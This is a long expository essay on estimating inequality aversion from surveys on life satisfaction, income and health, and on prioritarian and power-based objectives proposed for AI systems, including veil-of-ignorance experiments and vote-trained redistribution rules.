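Neither score was related to politics. The correlation between inequality aversion and a five-question left-right scale was −0.05. With about 270 respondents, that rules out a strong relationship but is compatible with a true correlation as large as −0.17. Cooper and colleagues suggest that questions about life satisfaction, unlike questions about money, do not trigger people's party loyalties. They also point out that the gambles gave no information about who is currently well off, so respondents could not use them to judge the status quo.

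The paper suggests two reasons why people might be more careful with others' lives than with their own. They may have a habit of precaution learned in situations less certain than a survey, and they may be unsure what other people would want. A third possible reason is that a patient who picks the risky treatment consents to the risk, while a policymaker imposes it on others. Respondents also always answered the societal gambles after the first four personal ones, so the design cannot separate the effect of deciding for others from the effect of having already answered several similar questions.

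### How much the lowest step counts

The λ values can be multiplied to compare distant parts of the scale. If λ is 6.1 at satisfaction levels 4, 6 and 8, then each two-point step, starting with 2 to 4, is worth 6.1 times the next. The step from 2 to 4 is therefore worth 6.1³, or about 227, times the step from 8 to 10. With a personal λ of 2.2, it is worth about 11 times as much.

Another recent British survey found a far gentler curve. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) questioned a representative sample of 2,068 people about life satisfaction. They estimated a median inequality-aversion parameter of 0.48, which is close to adding up the square roots of people's life satisfaction. The table gives the value of each step relative to the highest step.

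| Basis | 2 to 4 | 4 to 6 | 6 to 8 | 8 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layard and Oparina, 0.48 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Cooper and colleagues, personal (λ = 2.2) | 11 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Cooper and colleagues, societal (λ = 6.1) | 227 | 37 | 6.1 | 1 |

The personal result may be consistent with Layard and Oparina's curve, on which λ would be between 1.1 and 1.3 at each level. Someone with that curve would refuse every gamble at 1 in 2 and accept every gamble at 1 in 5, and the grid would assign her a λ of 2.2. The societal result conflicts with the curve, because refusing a gamble at 1 in 5 requires a λ above 4. With λ between 4 and 9, the lowest step is worth between 64 (4³) and 729 (9³) times as much as the highest.

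There is also reason to doubt the figure of 227 itself. It is the product of the medians from three separate questions, and there may be no respondent whose own answers multiply to 227. Suppose three people answer the three societal gambles with 0.4, 6.1 and 30.6, each in a different order, so that each gamble gets each answer once. The median is 6.1 for every gamble, which gives 227, but for each person the lowest step is worth only about 75 times the highest (0.4 × 6.1 × 30.6).

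A more serious problem is that chaining assumes a step has the same value whether someone gains it or loses it. The step from 6 to 8 is a gain in the gamble that starts at 6 and a loss in the gamble that starts at 8. According to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from their current position and give losses more weight than equal gains. Someone who chooses this way could have the same λ at every level and still value a rise from 2 to 4 exactly as much as a rise from 8 to 10. In every gamble the certain option kept things as they were, so it is hard to tell this person's answers from those of someone with a steep curve.

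The answers give this explanation some support. With a fixed γ, equal steps should produce a smaller λ higher up the scale, as they do on Layard and Oparina's curve. But the median societal λ was the same at levels 4, 6 and 8, and the upper quartile was highest at 8. At least a quarter of respondents refused a policy that would raise 99 people in 100 from 8 to 10 because the other would fall to 6. A Kolm-Pollak curve gives a constant λ, so a prioritarian could still accept the medians. But a person at 6 has a moderately satisfying life, so refusing to let one person in a hundred fall that far looks more like an objection to harming anybody than concern for the badly off.

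None of the societal gambles began with some people worse off than others. Respondents therefore never had to say whether they would take something from people at 10 to help somebody at 2, which is the choice a prioritarian rule is usually meant to guide.

### What the scale leaves open

If a rise from 2 to 4 improves a person's life more than a rise from 8 to 10, even a utilitarian will have a λ above 1. Some economists argue that the steps are equal, partly because people asked to use a 0 to 10 scale tend to treat them as equal. *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, a Happier Lives Institute pilot with 128 respondents, found tentative evidence that people use the scale roughly linearly. Cooper and colleagues reply that steps that look equal on a scale need not have equal value to the person choosing. They are right, but their reply doesn't settle how much of λ comes from the scale, from attitudes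 to risk, and from priority to the worse off.

Individual respondents may not see the steps as equal. The median ratings are evenly spaced, but someone who rated A, B and C at 9, 8 and 5 would have a λ of 3 at B if she valued every point equally.

The personal and societal gambles can be compared because they use the same lives and the same scale. If we follow Adler and Treich and measure well-being by the risks people accept for themselves, the personal curve becomes the well-being scale, and any extra steepness in the societal curve is the prioritarian's g. A unit of well-being in the lowest step then counts about 21 times as much as one in the highest (227 divided by 10.6), which is still a strong priority but only about a tenth of the headline figure. This assumes that the whole difference between the two kinds of gamble comes from concern for the worse off rather than reluctance to impose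 risks on other people.

### An equivalent level for the whole country

Cooper and colleagues used their curves to summarise life satisfaction in the UK, where the mean was 7.45. They calculated the equally distributed equivalent, which they call "representative life satisfaction".

| Curve | Using the mean of respondents' curves | Using the median |
|---|---|---|
| Personal risk | 6.99 | 6.80 |
| Societal inequality | 6.53 | 5.69 |

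On the lowest figure, a typical respondent would accept a loss of almost 1.8 points of average satisfaction to make everyone equal. The authors call this striking, but add that the median respondent is nearly indifferent between losing 0.9 points and losing 1.8, because the curve is nearly flat there.

Suppose 6% of a population score 3 and the rest are split evenly between 7 and 9, so the mean is 7.7. Under a curve with a constant λ of 6.1 for every two points, the equivalent is 5.9. Moving the lowest group to 4 raises the equivalent to 6.6, and moving it to 2 lowers it to 5.0, although the mean changes by only 0.06 each way. The published calculation put all answers from 0 to 4 in one band, and the UK's statistics office is less certain about the numbers in that range. A steep curve therefore makes the national figure depend heavily on the least reliable part of the data. Cooper and colleagues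 acknowledge that the measure is sensitive, and recommend comparing policies by average utility.

To average different people's curves, the researchers first put them on a common scale. They divided each person's curve by its standard deviation across the present UK population, a method known as variance normalisation, which is meant to give everyone an equal vote. In the same imaginary population, with the lowest group at 3, one respondent, Paula, counts every point equally, and another, Sam, cares only about getting people out of the lowest group. After normalisation, moving a person from 3 to 7 is worth 2.6 on Paula's curve and 4.2 on Sam's, because all the variation in Sam's curve is at the bottom of the scale. Moving a person from 7 to 9 is worth 1.3 on Paula's curve and nothing on Sam's.

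That is a reasonable reading of equal influence, but the result depends on the reference population. If a fifth of people were at 3, Sam's figure would fall from 4.2 to 2.5, so his unchanged opinion would carry less weight because more people were badly off. The median avoids this problem but ignores how strongly people feel.

### Small chances and the risk of death

People often act as though small probabilities were larger than they are. Someone who refuses a 1 in 1,000 risk may be treating it like 1 in 50, so a distorted sense of probability could show up in the survey as extreme aversion. Cooper and colleagues tested for this with a formula from the psychologists Richard Gonzalez and George Wu, who measured such distortions in 1999. For Gonzalez and Wu's median participant, a chance of 1 in a million has the weight of about 1 in 500. With that correction, the reductions from the UK mean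 are between 0.30 and 0.74 points, down from 0.46 to 1.76. With the figures for their most extreme participant, the reductions are at most 0.36.

The authors stress that nobody has measured these distortions for chances below 1 in 100, so the formula is an extrapolation at the lowest odds. But the median answers fell between 1 in 2 and 1 in 10, where it is based on data. Applying the median correction in that range lowers the personal λ from 2.2 to about 1.5 and the societal λ from 6.1 to about 2.4. The lowest step is then worth about 3 times the highest on the personal curve and about 15 times on the societal one, so the direction of the findings is unchanged but the curves lose most of their steepness.

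It is less clear whether to make the correction for the societal gambles, where "one person in ten" is a share of a population. A policymaker who refuses to harm a tenth of the people may have understood the number correctly.

In the gambles involving death, some respondents refused to let even one person in a million die to raise everybody else from 2 to 4, which makes their λ infinite. The authors therefore re-estimated the societal curves without death. About 17% of respondents left at least one of the first eight gambles unresolved. Some said that they lacked context, found it hard to decide for others or were uncomfortable with questions about mortality. The completion rate rose to 90% when death was not involved. Such refusals may reflect a conviction that one should not trade lives for comfort, which no curve over levels of satisfaction can properly represent.

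The measurements are also noisy. Only 53% of respondents made personal choices that fitted their estimated curve well. The societal curves can't be checked this way, because four answers determine four unknown values, leaving no answers to test the fit. However, 20 people in a pilot who answered under supervision on a video call took longer but showed no significant difference in risk tolerance, so the results probably don't just reflect careless clicking.

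### Two studies that traded years of life

Two earlier British studies measured the value of different states with the time trade-off, in which people say how many years of life they would give up to spend the rest in a better state. The method avoids distorted probabilities because it involves no gambling, but it cannot show priority to the worse off because it involves no other people.

*Eliciting preference weights for life satisfaction* (Peasgood and colleagues, 2018) measured a utility curve for the life satisfaction scale with a sample of about 75 and found it mildly concave. Cooper and colleagues think their curve may be steeper because they tied points on the scale to descriptions of lives, which the earlier study did not do.

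Peasgood's respondents rated death as about equal to a life at 2 out of 10, and the point of indifference in the Happier Lives Institute pilot was 1.3. In Cooper's survey, two-thirds of the people offered a chance to move from 2 to 4 at the risk of death were averse to the gamble even for themselves, although they would have had almost nothing to lose if they had felt the same way about death. People evidently react differently to giving up years at the end of a life than to risking immediate death.

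In *Valuing the EQ Health and Wellbeing Short*, Mukuria, Peasgood and colleagues (2023) interviewed 520 people about a questionnaire that covers nine areas, including pain, mobility, loneliness and control over daily life, each with five levels of severity. They combined time trade-offs with choices between pairs of states. On their pilot scale, a state with no problems has a value of 1 and death a value of 0.

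| Severity in all nine areas | Value | Drop from the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 0.768 | 0.232 |
| Level 3 | 0.591 | 0.177 |
| Level 4 | −0.015 | 0.606 |
| Level 5 | −0.384 | 0.369 |

Cooper and colleagues describe this curve as concave until it reaches zero. The sharp fall between levels 3 and 4 fits that description, but the first drop is larger than the second, so in these figures the curve is concave at only one point. The levels are also verbal labels (for pain: none, slight, moderate, severe and very severe), which may not be evenly spaced. The study shows that people place a high value on avoiding severe problems, but it is little help in choosing a γ.

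People disagreed a good deal about states below zero. Just over half of Mukuria and colleagues' respondents rated the worst state as worse than death. Cooper's survey included no states worse than death, although prioritarians consider lives in such states the most urgent.

### From preferences to a rule

All these answers concern imaginary choices, so Cooper and colleagues suggest checking their curves against decisions that the public has actually made by consensus. Even if the curves predicted those decisions perfectly, they would only show what people prefer, and someone would still have to argue that those preferences are right. Respondents also saw one gamble at a time, and nobody asked them whether they accept that raising one person's life satisfaction from 2 to 4 outweighs raising 226 people's from 8 to 10. Many would probably revise their answers if they saw this implication, much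 as Nebel and Stefánsson's readers may withdraw their small refusals.

Cooper and colleagues see the choice as partly ethical. If aversion to risk is a bias, policymakers should correct for it, and if it is a considered preference, they should respect it. The two readings can lead to very different recommendations, and Cooper and colleagues say this applies equally to AI systems that support policymaking. They reject the plain average as a summary of national well-being, whereas the UK government's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021) proposed counting a one-point gain equally whatever a person's starting level.

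They mainly recommend that AI systems deciding on behalf of others, especially large populations, be more precautionary, because people are more careful with others' lives than with their own. They add that the lack of a link with politics may make such systems easier to design, and warn that misreported well-being in training data could distort what a system learns.

The call for precaution fits the gambles in the survey, in which everyone started out equal. A system with a societal λ of 6.1 would refuse to raise 85 people in 100 from 8 to 10 if the other 15 fell to 6. In an unequal population, though, the same system would lower 200 people from 10 to 8 if that raised a single person from 2 to 4. A designer who adopted the curve out of caution would get a system that redistributes aggressively, even though the survey's respondents never considered redistribution.

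Cooper and colleagues think their curves could be useful where officials already use numbers to help them decide, such as in health economics and transport planning. But they do not propose handing decisions over to such a formula. They hold that human rights apply whatever the result of a utility calculation, and that AI systems need limits they cannot cross to increase total utility. They write that any system that needs these utilities should not operate without human supervision, "certainly not at the present time, and perhaps never".

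## Experiments on inequality aversion in income, health and rules for AI

The gambles with life satisfaction could not distinguish a respondent's concern for the worse off from her reluctance to expose other people to risk. Economists who study income and health have tried to separate them by varying who bears the consequences of a choice and what the respondent knows about her own position. AI researchers have since used similar methods to ask what rule an AI system should follow.

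### Taking the respondent's own risk out of the question

Suppose everyone in one society earns £40,000, while in a second society, half the people earn £20,000 and half earn £80,000. A respondent prefers the first, although its average income is £10,000 lower. The meaning of her answer depends on what the researcher told her.

| What the respondent is told | What her answer can reflect |
|---|---|
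| She will live in the society she picks, with an equal chance of being anyone | Caution about her own income, dislike of inequality, or both |
| She will live there, and her own income is the same either way | How much she minds living among unequal incomes |
| She will not live there, and the outcomes for other people are certain | Her view of how income should be distributed |
| She faces the same odds as a private lottery, and nobody else is affected | Caution about her own income |

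Comparing the first row with the last isolates the effect of other people's involvement. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment of this kind by the economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch. Behind a veil of ignorance, her participants gave more priority to the worst-off position when their decision also affected others than when it affected only themselves, a difference that caution about their own payoffs cannot explain.

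The simplest question for someone who is not affected by a transfer comes from the economist Arthur Okun, who imagined carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket. The respondent says how much can leak before she would stop the transfer. Suppose the richer person has twice the poorer person's income, and the respondent would take £1 from the richer person as long as at least 25p reaches the poorer one. She then gives a small gain to the poorer person four times the weight of the same gain to the richer person. In the γ family, this weight is the income ratio raised to the power γ, so 2^γ = 4 and her γ is 2. If the richer person had ten times the income, the same answer would imply a γ of about 0.6.

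### Income

*Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?* (Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman, 2005) measured both attitudes through choices between imagined societies and between lotteries. The median respondent's relative risk aversion was between 2 and 3. Relative risk aversion is defined by the same formula as γ but describes caution about one's own income. Someone with a value of 2 finds an even chance of £20,000 or £80,000 as good as a certain £32,000. At a value of 3, the equivalent certain amount is about £27,000. Economists often use relative risk aversion to measure aversion to social inequality, applying Harsanyi's veil argument to money.

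Most respondents also disliked inequality itself and would pay to live in a more equal society. This is evidence of more than risk aversion, but it is not quite priority to the worse off. A person might pay for equality because she expects less crime or would enjoy her neighbours' company more. In the model that Carlsson and colleagues fitted, a rise in a rich person's income can even make society worse. No value of γ can represent that view, because a prioritarian's curve always rises.

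Women and left-wing voters were more averse to both risk and inequality. Cooper and colleagues found no such link with politics when they asked about life satisfaction.

*Specific egalitarianism* (Costa-Font and Cowell, 2025) used representative surveys from England to compare inequality aversion in income and health. Some questions were direct trade-offs and others were lotteries for an imaginary grandchild. Average inequality aversion ranged from 0.8 to 1.5 for income and was around 0.8 for health, and how the two compared depended on the type of question. Risk aversion and locus of control (how far people believe that their own actions determine what happens to them) were among the main predictors of answers in both domains. Changing the question therefore does not entirely remove the influence of risk attitudes, although the same temperament may underlie both risk aversion and inequality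 aversion.

Even an accurate estimate of inequality aversion in income would combine priority to the worse off with the diminishing value of money. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, an extra pound adds ten times as much well-being for someone on £10,000 as for someone on £100,000. At a γ of 1.5 for income, the poorer person's pound counts about 32 times as much, so priority accounts for the remaining factor of 3.2. At 0.8 it counts only 6.3 times as much, so a given gain in well-being would matter less when the poorer person gets it. If well-being rises with the square root of income instead, the same 0.8 implies that the poorer person's gains in well-being count twice as much. The range in Costa-Font and Cowell is therefore compatible with moderate priority to the worse off, with none, and with a slight bias against them.

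### Health

*Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* (Robson, Asaria and colleagues, 2016) analysed 244 people's answers to an online survey. The survey gave the expected years of life in full health as 62 for the poorest fifth of the English population and 74 for the richest fifth. An animated video then presented different points of view to encourage respondents to think before answering.

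Respondents chose seven times between two government programmes. Programme A always raised the poorest fifth to 65 years and the richest to 81. Programme B always raised the richest to 77, and began by raising the poorest to 70. The poorest fifth's gain under B then shrank from one choice to the next. The point at which a respondent switched to A, or called the two equally good, gives her γ. For example, if she is torn when B gives the poorest fifth 65.5 years, then (65, 81) and (65.5, 77) must have the same prioritarian score:

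65^(1−γ) + 81^(1−γ) = 65.5^(1−γ) + 77^(1−γ)

The solution is a γ of 10.95, which is also the median that Robson and colleagues report. Other switching points give these values:

| Level of the poorest fifth under B when she is torn | Years they gain for the four that the richest give up | γ |
|---|---|---|
| 69 | 4 | 0 |
| 68 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 67 | 2 | 3.9 |
| 66 | 1 | 7.4 |
| 65.5 | 0.5 | 10.95 |

At the starting levels, a γ of 10.95 makes a small gain to the poorest fifth worth about seven times as much as the same gain to the richest fifth. The reported confidence interval runs from 10.95 to 10.95 because the median stayed in one answer category whenever the researchers resampled the data, so its zero width doesn't show that the estimate is precise. The last two rows of the table differ by half a year of health and by 3.5 in γ.

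Respondents also disagreed a good deal, which the median does not show. After weighting, 51% traded total health against the health of the poorest at some finite rate, 3% maximised the total, 16% favoured the rich and less than 4% followed maximin. Another 27%, whom Robson and colleagues call egalitarians, would give up even health gains for the poorest fifth to narrow the gap.

Those egalitarians accept the levelling down that Parfit thought absurd, and there are too many of them to dismiss as careless respondents. Some may have picked the programme for the poor every time as a protest, or without reading the numbers. But Robson and colleagues also report two Spanish studies in which the median respondent always chose that programme, so no γ could describe the median response. Summarising such a population by its median γ means assuming that a quarter or more of its members do not mean their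 answers, or that it does not matter whether they do.

An earlier British study by Paul Dolan and Aki Tsuchiya used the same basic questionnaire and gave a γ of 28.9. Robson and colleagues suggest the difference may have arisen partly because Dolan and Tsuchiya interviewed people face to face, which may have made respondents want to seem fair-minded. They also point out that the earlier study showed no video to slow people down, and that its half-year answer categories let people express more extreme views.

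### Why the numbers do not transfer

For health in England alone, the estimates are 0.8, 10.95 and 28.9. Using the health levels in Robson and colleagues' survey, a year for the poorest fifth would count 1.15, 7 or 166 times as much as a year for the richest fifth. The studies differed in their questions, samples and how they presented the choice, so nobody can say which difference matters most.

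The health and income estimates differ partly because incomes vary far more than healthy lifespans. The richest fifth's healthy lives are only about 19% longer than the poorest fifth's, so inequality aversion has to be very high to give the two groups noticeably different weights. Applying the health estimate of 10.95 to incomes of £10,000 and £100,000 would make an extra pound for the poorer person count almost 90 billion times as much as one for the richer person. Applying the income estimate of 1.5 to health would give the poorest fifth's health about 30% more weight than the richest fifth's.

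γ also depends on where we set the zero point. If we count only the healthy years after age 50, the same answer gives a γ of 3.25 instead of 10.95. Robson and colleagues also fitted the Kolm-Pollak form, which does not depend on the zero point, and found a weight of 6.2 for the poorest fifth. A weight like this, for two named groups at stated levels, is much safer to quote than γ.

Another problem is that respondents knew from the groups' names that the people with shorter lives were also poor, so some may have been compensating for poverty rather than ill health. They might have accepted fewer sacrifices if the survey had compared two equally rich regions.

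A γ for well-being therefore has to come from questions about well-being. Layard and Oparina's 0.48 for life satisfaction is at least the right kind of estimate, though the life satisfaction scale raises its own difficulties. Averaging it with the figures for income and health would be a mistake, because the three numbers are exponents on different quantities.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

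In five online studies with 2,508 participants, Weidinger and colleagues, at DeepMind and Oxford, asked people to choose a rule instead of valuing outcomes. In each game, four players harvested trees from fields of different density, and an AI assistant could add to the harvests. Each harvested tree raised that player's bonus. In four of the studies, the researchers told participants that the other three players were people, but they were bots.

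Each participant chose a principle for the assistant to follow. Under "Collect as many trees as possible", the assistant mostly helped the players in dense fields, where it could gather more. Under the alternative, it collected trees for the most disadvantaged players. Some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose. The others chose behind a veil of ignorance and learned their field only afterwards.

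In four of the five studies, participants behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged more often than informed participants did. Their odds of doing so were 9.3 times as high in the small first study, and 2.6 and 2.2 times as high in the two large preregistered studies, which are a better guide. If half of the informed participants made that choice, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that 72% of those behind the veil did. *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023) includes a chart in which the share behind the veil is almost 75%. The chart's written description gives the informed group's share as almost 25%, but also as about half the share behind the veil, which would be about 37%, so the description is a poor guide to the size of the gap.

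Weidinger and colleagues describe the chosen principle as both prioritarian and maximising the minimum outcome, but participants' choices do not distinguish between the two. If the assistant could gather twice as many trees for a player whose harvest was already four times as large, anyone with a γ above about 0.5 would still tell it to help the worse-off player, at least for small amounts. So the experiment shows whether most people's γ is above or below some modest threshold.

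Whether the veil works through fairness or caution is less clear than the paper suggests. In the first study, answers to a question about risk accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness, equality or equitability in participants' explanations of their choices accounted for 51.2%. But the risk question was general, whereas participants explained their choices straight after making them, so we would expect the explanations to match the choices.

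The fourth study makes it harder to explain the veil's effect by fairness alone. The researchers truthfully told participants that the other players were bots, so nobody else could gain or lose anything. The veil still made people more likely to choose the principle that helps the worst off, with odds 4.5 times as high. Caution would explain this, and so would a habit of fairness that people apply even to software. Participants mentioned fairness more often when they believed they were playing with humans, so it was probably part of the explanation.

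The wording of the principles may matter too. In the fifth study, participants saw charts of the results labelled "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil had no statistically significant effect on their choices. The researchers take this as a sign that people need a verbal description to reason morally. Alternatively, the word "disadvantaged" may account for part of the effect seen with verbal descriptions. With 196 people in the analysis, the study may also have been too small to detect a moderate effect.

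After the game, the researchers moved each participant to a random field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. They were most interested in people who now stood to lose by repeating their choice. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged behind the veil chose it again, against 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their position. This comparison overstates the veil's effect, because many people who knew they were in poor fields had presumably chosen that principle for their own benefit and so had good reason to drop it. A fairer comparison is with participants who chose the larger harvest behind the veil, of whom only 29% repeated their choice when they stood to lose by it. People who chose behind the veil were thus more likely to stick with priority to the worse off than with the larger harvest, although the extra round was hypothetical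 and no money was at stake.

### A redistribution rule trained on votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to invent a money-sharing rule that people would vote for, rather than giving people a list of principles.

Four players each received coins at the start of every round, 10 for one player and between 2 and 10 for each of the others. They could keep their coins or put some into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule paid it out again. Take a round in which the richer player has 10 coins and puts in 5, while the three poorer ones have 2 coins each and put in everything. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6, and the three rules that the researchers used as rivals would pay it out like this:

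| Rule | Basis of payment | To the richer player | To each poorer player | Votes for the AI's rule against this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

The liberal egalitarian rule gives the poorer players generous returns, but the richer player loses half of what she puts in. She then has little reason to contribute, so there is less to share.

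To find a better rule, Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how earlier participants had played. They then trained another network to pay out the fund in ways that won more votes from these simulated players. New human players tried the resulting rule and a rival rule for ten rounds each, then voted on which to play again for money.

The learned rule broadly paid people according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, as the liberal egalitarian rule does, but it gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. Overall, it beat each rival in the table, although it did no better than the liberal egalitarian rule when endowments were most unequal. It also won 62.4% of the vote against human referees whom the researchers had trained and paid per vote. The referees were less willing than the rule to give the richer player a low payment, and they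 rewarded poorer players too little for contributing most of their coins.

Another version, trained on simulated players who cared only about their own returns, paid mainly the poorer players. The richer player soon stopped contributing and everyone ended up with less, so 57.2% of voters preferred the original. A prioritarian who foresaw this would also have preferred the original, because it left the poorer players better off.

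The popular rule narrowed the gap between rich and poor, but it is hard to interpret as a preference for any γ, because a social welfare function depends only on how well off people end up. The learned rule depends on what players did, and would give almost nothing from the fund to a poor player who contributed nothing.

The voters also did not have to be impartial, since they knew their own endowments and were voting on their own future earnings. Koster and colleagues found that the best predictor of a vote was a player's payment relative to her endowment, and they built the simulated voters accordingly. One more coin therefore moved the vote of a player with 2 coins five times as far as that of a player with 10, and the poorer players had three of the four votes. Under those conditions, a system designed only to win votes would favour the poor. With three rich players and one poor one,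 it might well favour the rich. The researchers acknowledge the danger of a tyranny of the majority and suggest adding protections for minorities to the system's objective.

Saetra (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, objects to the name "Democratic AI" and calls the method experimental economics coupled with machine learning. This description is fair, since nobody debated the rules or proposed their own. Koster and colleagues also call it a research method and say they do not endorse government by AI. Research using such methods has continued, and *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews their use in designing auctions and tax policies.

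### From a majority's choice to the right rule

Most participants in these studies will accept some reduction in the total to help the worst off. In Robson and colleagues' survey, 82% would. A designer whose system maximises only total health, or total trees, therefore cannot claim to be following majority opinion. The experiments are much less helpful for deciding how large a reduction to accept, and they do not establish that the majority is right.

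In *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (Nautilus, 2023), Weidinger and Iason Gabriel call their work a proof of concept with a relatively small British sample. They say that experiments like theirs should not settle the principles for AI without a democratically legitimate process. They still conclude that prioritising the worst off is a good starting point, because people endorse it when they reason impartially. A utilitarian can accept every result and reject that inference. Harsanyi and Rawls both accepted the veil of ignorance but disagreed about what to choose behind it, and we cannot learn which participants reasoned well by counting their choices.

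The participants also had only two principles to choose from. In earlier laboratory work by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, people behind a veil of ignorance favoured mixed rules that guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximise the rest. Weidinger and colleagues suggest offering such a rule for AI systems and testing choices in areas such as healthcare and education. In their first study, the harvesting bonus was at most £1.50. Someone's willingness to give up part of that to help a stranger with a sparse field doesn't show how many lives that person would let a hospital's system leave unsaved in order to treat the sickest patients first.

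## Concave objectives proposed for AI agents

An AI agent picks actions by scoring the situations they lead to. A designer who wants the agent to favour the worse off therefore has to decide what it measures about each person, how it combines those measurements into a score, and how hard it tries to raise that score.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard made an early proposal in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He argued that no set of rules describes human values adequately, so an agent should learn them statistically and act on a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. He also discussed building Rawls's theory of justice into such a design. The literal way to do that is maximin. A milder way is to pass each person's valuation of an outcome through a concave function f and average the results. Suppose three people rate one outcome at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another at 0.6,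 0.6 and 0.5. The first outcome has the higher plain average, 0.63 to 0.57. With the square root as f, the second has the higher average, 0.752 to 0.738.

An agent of this kind needs to know what everybody values. Hibbard called his design "collectivist and intrusive" and said it went against his somewhat libertarian instincts. He defended it because the alternative, many AI systems competing on behalf of different owners, might be dangerous to humans.

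### Several goals or several people

Other researchers have applied the same concave functions to an agent's own goals, sometimes under the name soft maximin. Suppose a cleaning robot earns points for removing dust and for leaving the furniture intact. One plan scores 16 for dust and 0 for furniture, and another scores 6 for each. A plain sum favours the first plan, 16 to 12, while a sum of square roots favours the second, 4.9 to 4. Some goals have a target that the agent can overshoot, as the body has for temperature. For these, the designer can subtract the square of the distance from the target, which also gives a concave objective.

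Concave objectives are meant to guard against Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once it is heavily optimised. Under a plain sum, an agent can score well by raising whichever measure is easiest to raise and neglecting the rest. Under a concave function, the lower a measure already is, the more a further drop reduces the total score, so the agent has more reason to keep every measure from falling too low.

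Balancing goals does not by itself help the worse off. A system with one goal for a city's total health and another for its total education could balance the two perfectly while giving all the benefits to the richest district. Trading some health for education also need not involve one person being worse off than another, so the claims that Adler appeals to in defending the Pigou-Dalton principle do not arise. An argument for concavity across goals therefore does not justify giving priority to worse-off people, even though the code for both may look identical.

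### Human power in bits

The most fully worked-out concave objective for an AI agent adds up people's power rather than their well-being. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) describe a robot that tries to leave people able to get whatever they might turn out to want, without knowing or guessing what they actually want. They think people's preferences change too much, and are too hard to identify, for an agent to rely on them.

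It measures a person's power in four steps:

1. It lists her possible goals. A goal is a set of situations she might want to bring about, such as standing in a particular room.
2. For each goal, it estimates the probability that she would succeed if she had that goal. The estimate allows for her mistakes and habits, other people's behaviour and the robot's own.
3. It squares each probability and adds up the squares. The total, X, is her effective number of options.
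4. It takes the logarithm of X to base 2. This is her power W in bits, and each doubling of X adds one bit.

| Her situation | X | Power |
|---|---|---|
| She can choose any of eight outcomes for certain | 8 | 3 bits |
| She can choose either of two outcomes for certain | 2 | 1 bit |
| One outcome will happen whatever she does | 1 | 0 bits |
| She can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all | 1 | 0 bits |
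| Eight outcomes are equally likely whatever she does | 1/8 | −3 bits |

The squaring rewards reliability, as would any exponent above 1 (Heitzig and Potham chose 2). It also makes the rule treat one person's goals in the opposite way to how it treats different people. If a person has a 50% chance of achieving each of two goals, X is 0.5. If one goal becomes certain and the other impossible, X rises to 1. The robot would make that change without knowing which of the two goals she cares about.

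A success probability cannot exceed 1, so nobody can dominate the total by getting enormous satisfaction from something, which rules out one kind of utility monster. The drawback is that all goals count equally. Someone who can achieve any of 1,024 goals has ten bits of power, and if she can no longer achieve the one that matters most to her, such as getting a medicine, she loses only about 0.0014 bits. So the person with the least power by this measure may not be the person whose life is going worst.

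### From one person's power to everybody's

The robot applies −2^(−W) to each person's power W and adds the results. Since W is the base-2 logarithm of X, this equals −1/X, so two people's joint score is −1/X₁ − 1/X₂. The curve belongs to both families used in applied work, as a Kolm-Pollak curve when written as a function of bits and as the γ = 2 case of the γ family when written as a function of the number of options.

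| Power of the two people | Total options | Total bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 8 | 4 | −0.25 − 0.25 = −0.5 |
| (1, 3) | 10 | 4 | −0.5 − 0.125 = −0.625 |

The robot's objective ranks the equal outcome higher, although the unequal one contains more options. It scores (1, 3) no higher than about 1.68 bits for each person.

Heitzig and Potham argue for the curve by applying the axioms behind the prioritarian sum to power. They also think the robot's choices should stay the same if some new uncertainty halved everybody's chance of reaching every goal, and this requirement selects the exponential form. Halving the chances divides every X by four, which lowers each person's power by two bits, and a Kolm-Pollak ranking does not change when everybody loses the same amount.

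Heitzig and Potham revise the axioms in their successor paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They add a "disempowerment focus", which requires that adding a person of unlimited power leave the score unchanged. The curve must then rise towards zero without reaching it. A rising curve with a ceiling has to flatten out, so anyone who accepts this axiom has already accepted most of the aversion to inequality. Under another new axiom, some losses to one person cannot be offset by any gain to an equally powerful person. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such axioms may seem extreme, but defend them on the grounds that individuals have minimal rights.

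Because of the disempowerment focus, every additional person lowers the score, as with the γ = 2 curve over well-being. A robot that could influence births would therefore have a reason to prevent them. Adding a constant to the curve would fix this, but the axiom does not allow one. Both papers mention population ethics and the question of who counts as human as unsolved problems.

### The last bit

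A person with one bit of power can choose between two certain outcomes, and a person with none has no choice. Heitzig and Potham claim that no gain to a single other person who already has at least one bit can make up for taking away someone's last bit. In the proof, w is the other person's power before the change and v is their power after it.

- **Before.** The score is −½ − 2^(−w). Since w is at least 1, 2^(−w) is at most ½, so the score is at least −1.
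- **After.** The first person contributes −1 and the second contributes −2^(−v). That second term is negative however large v is, so the score is below −1.

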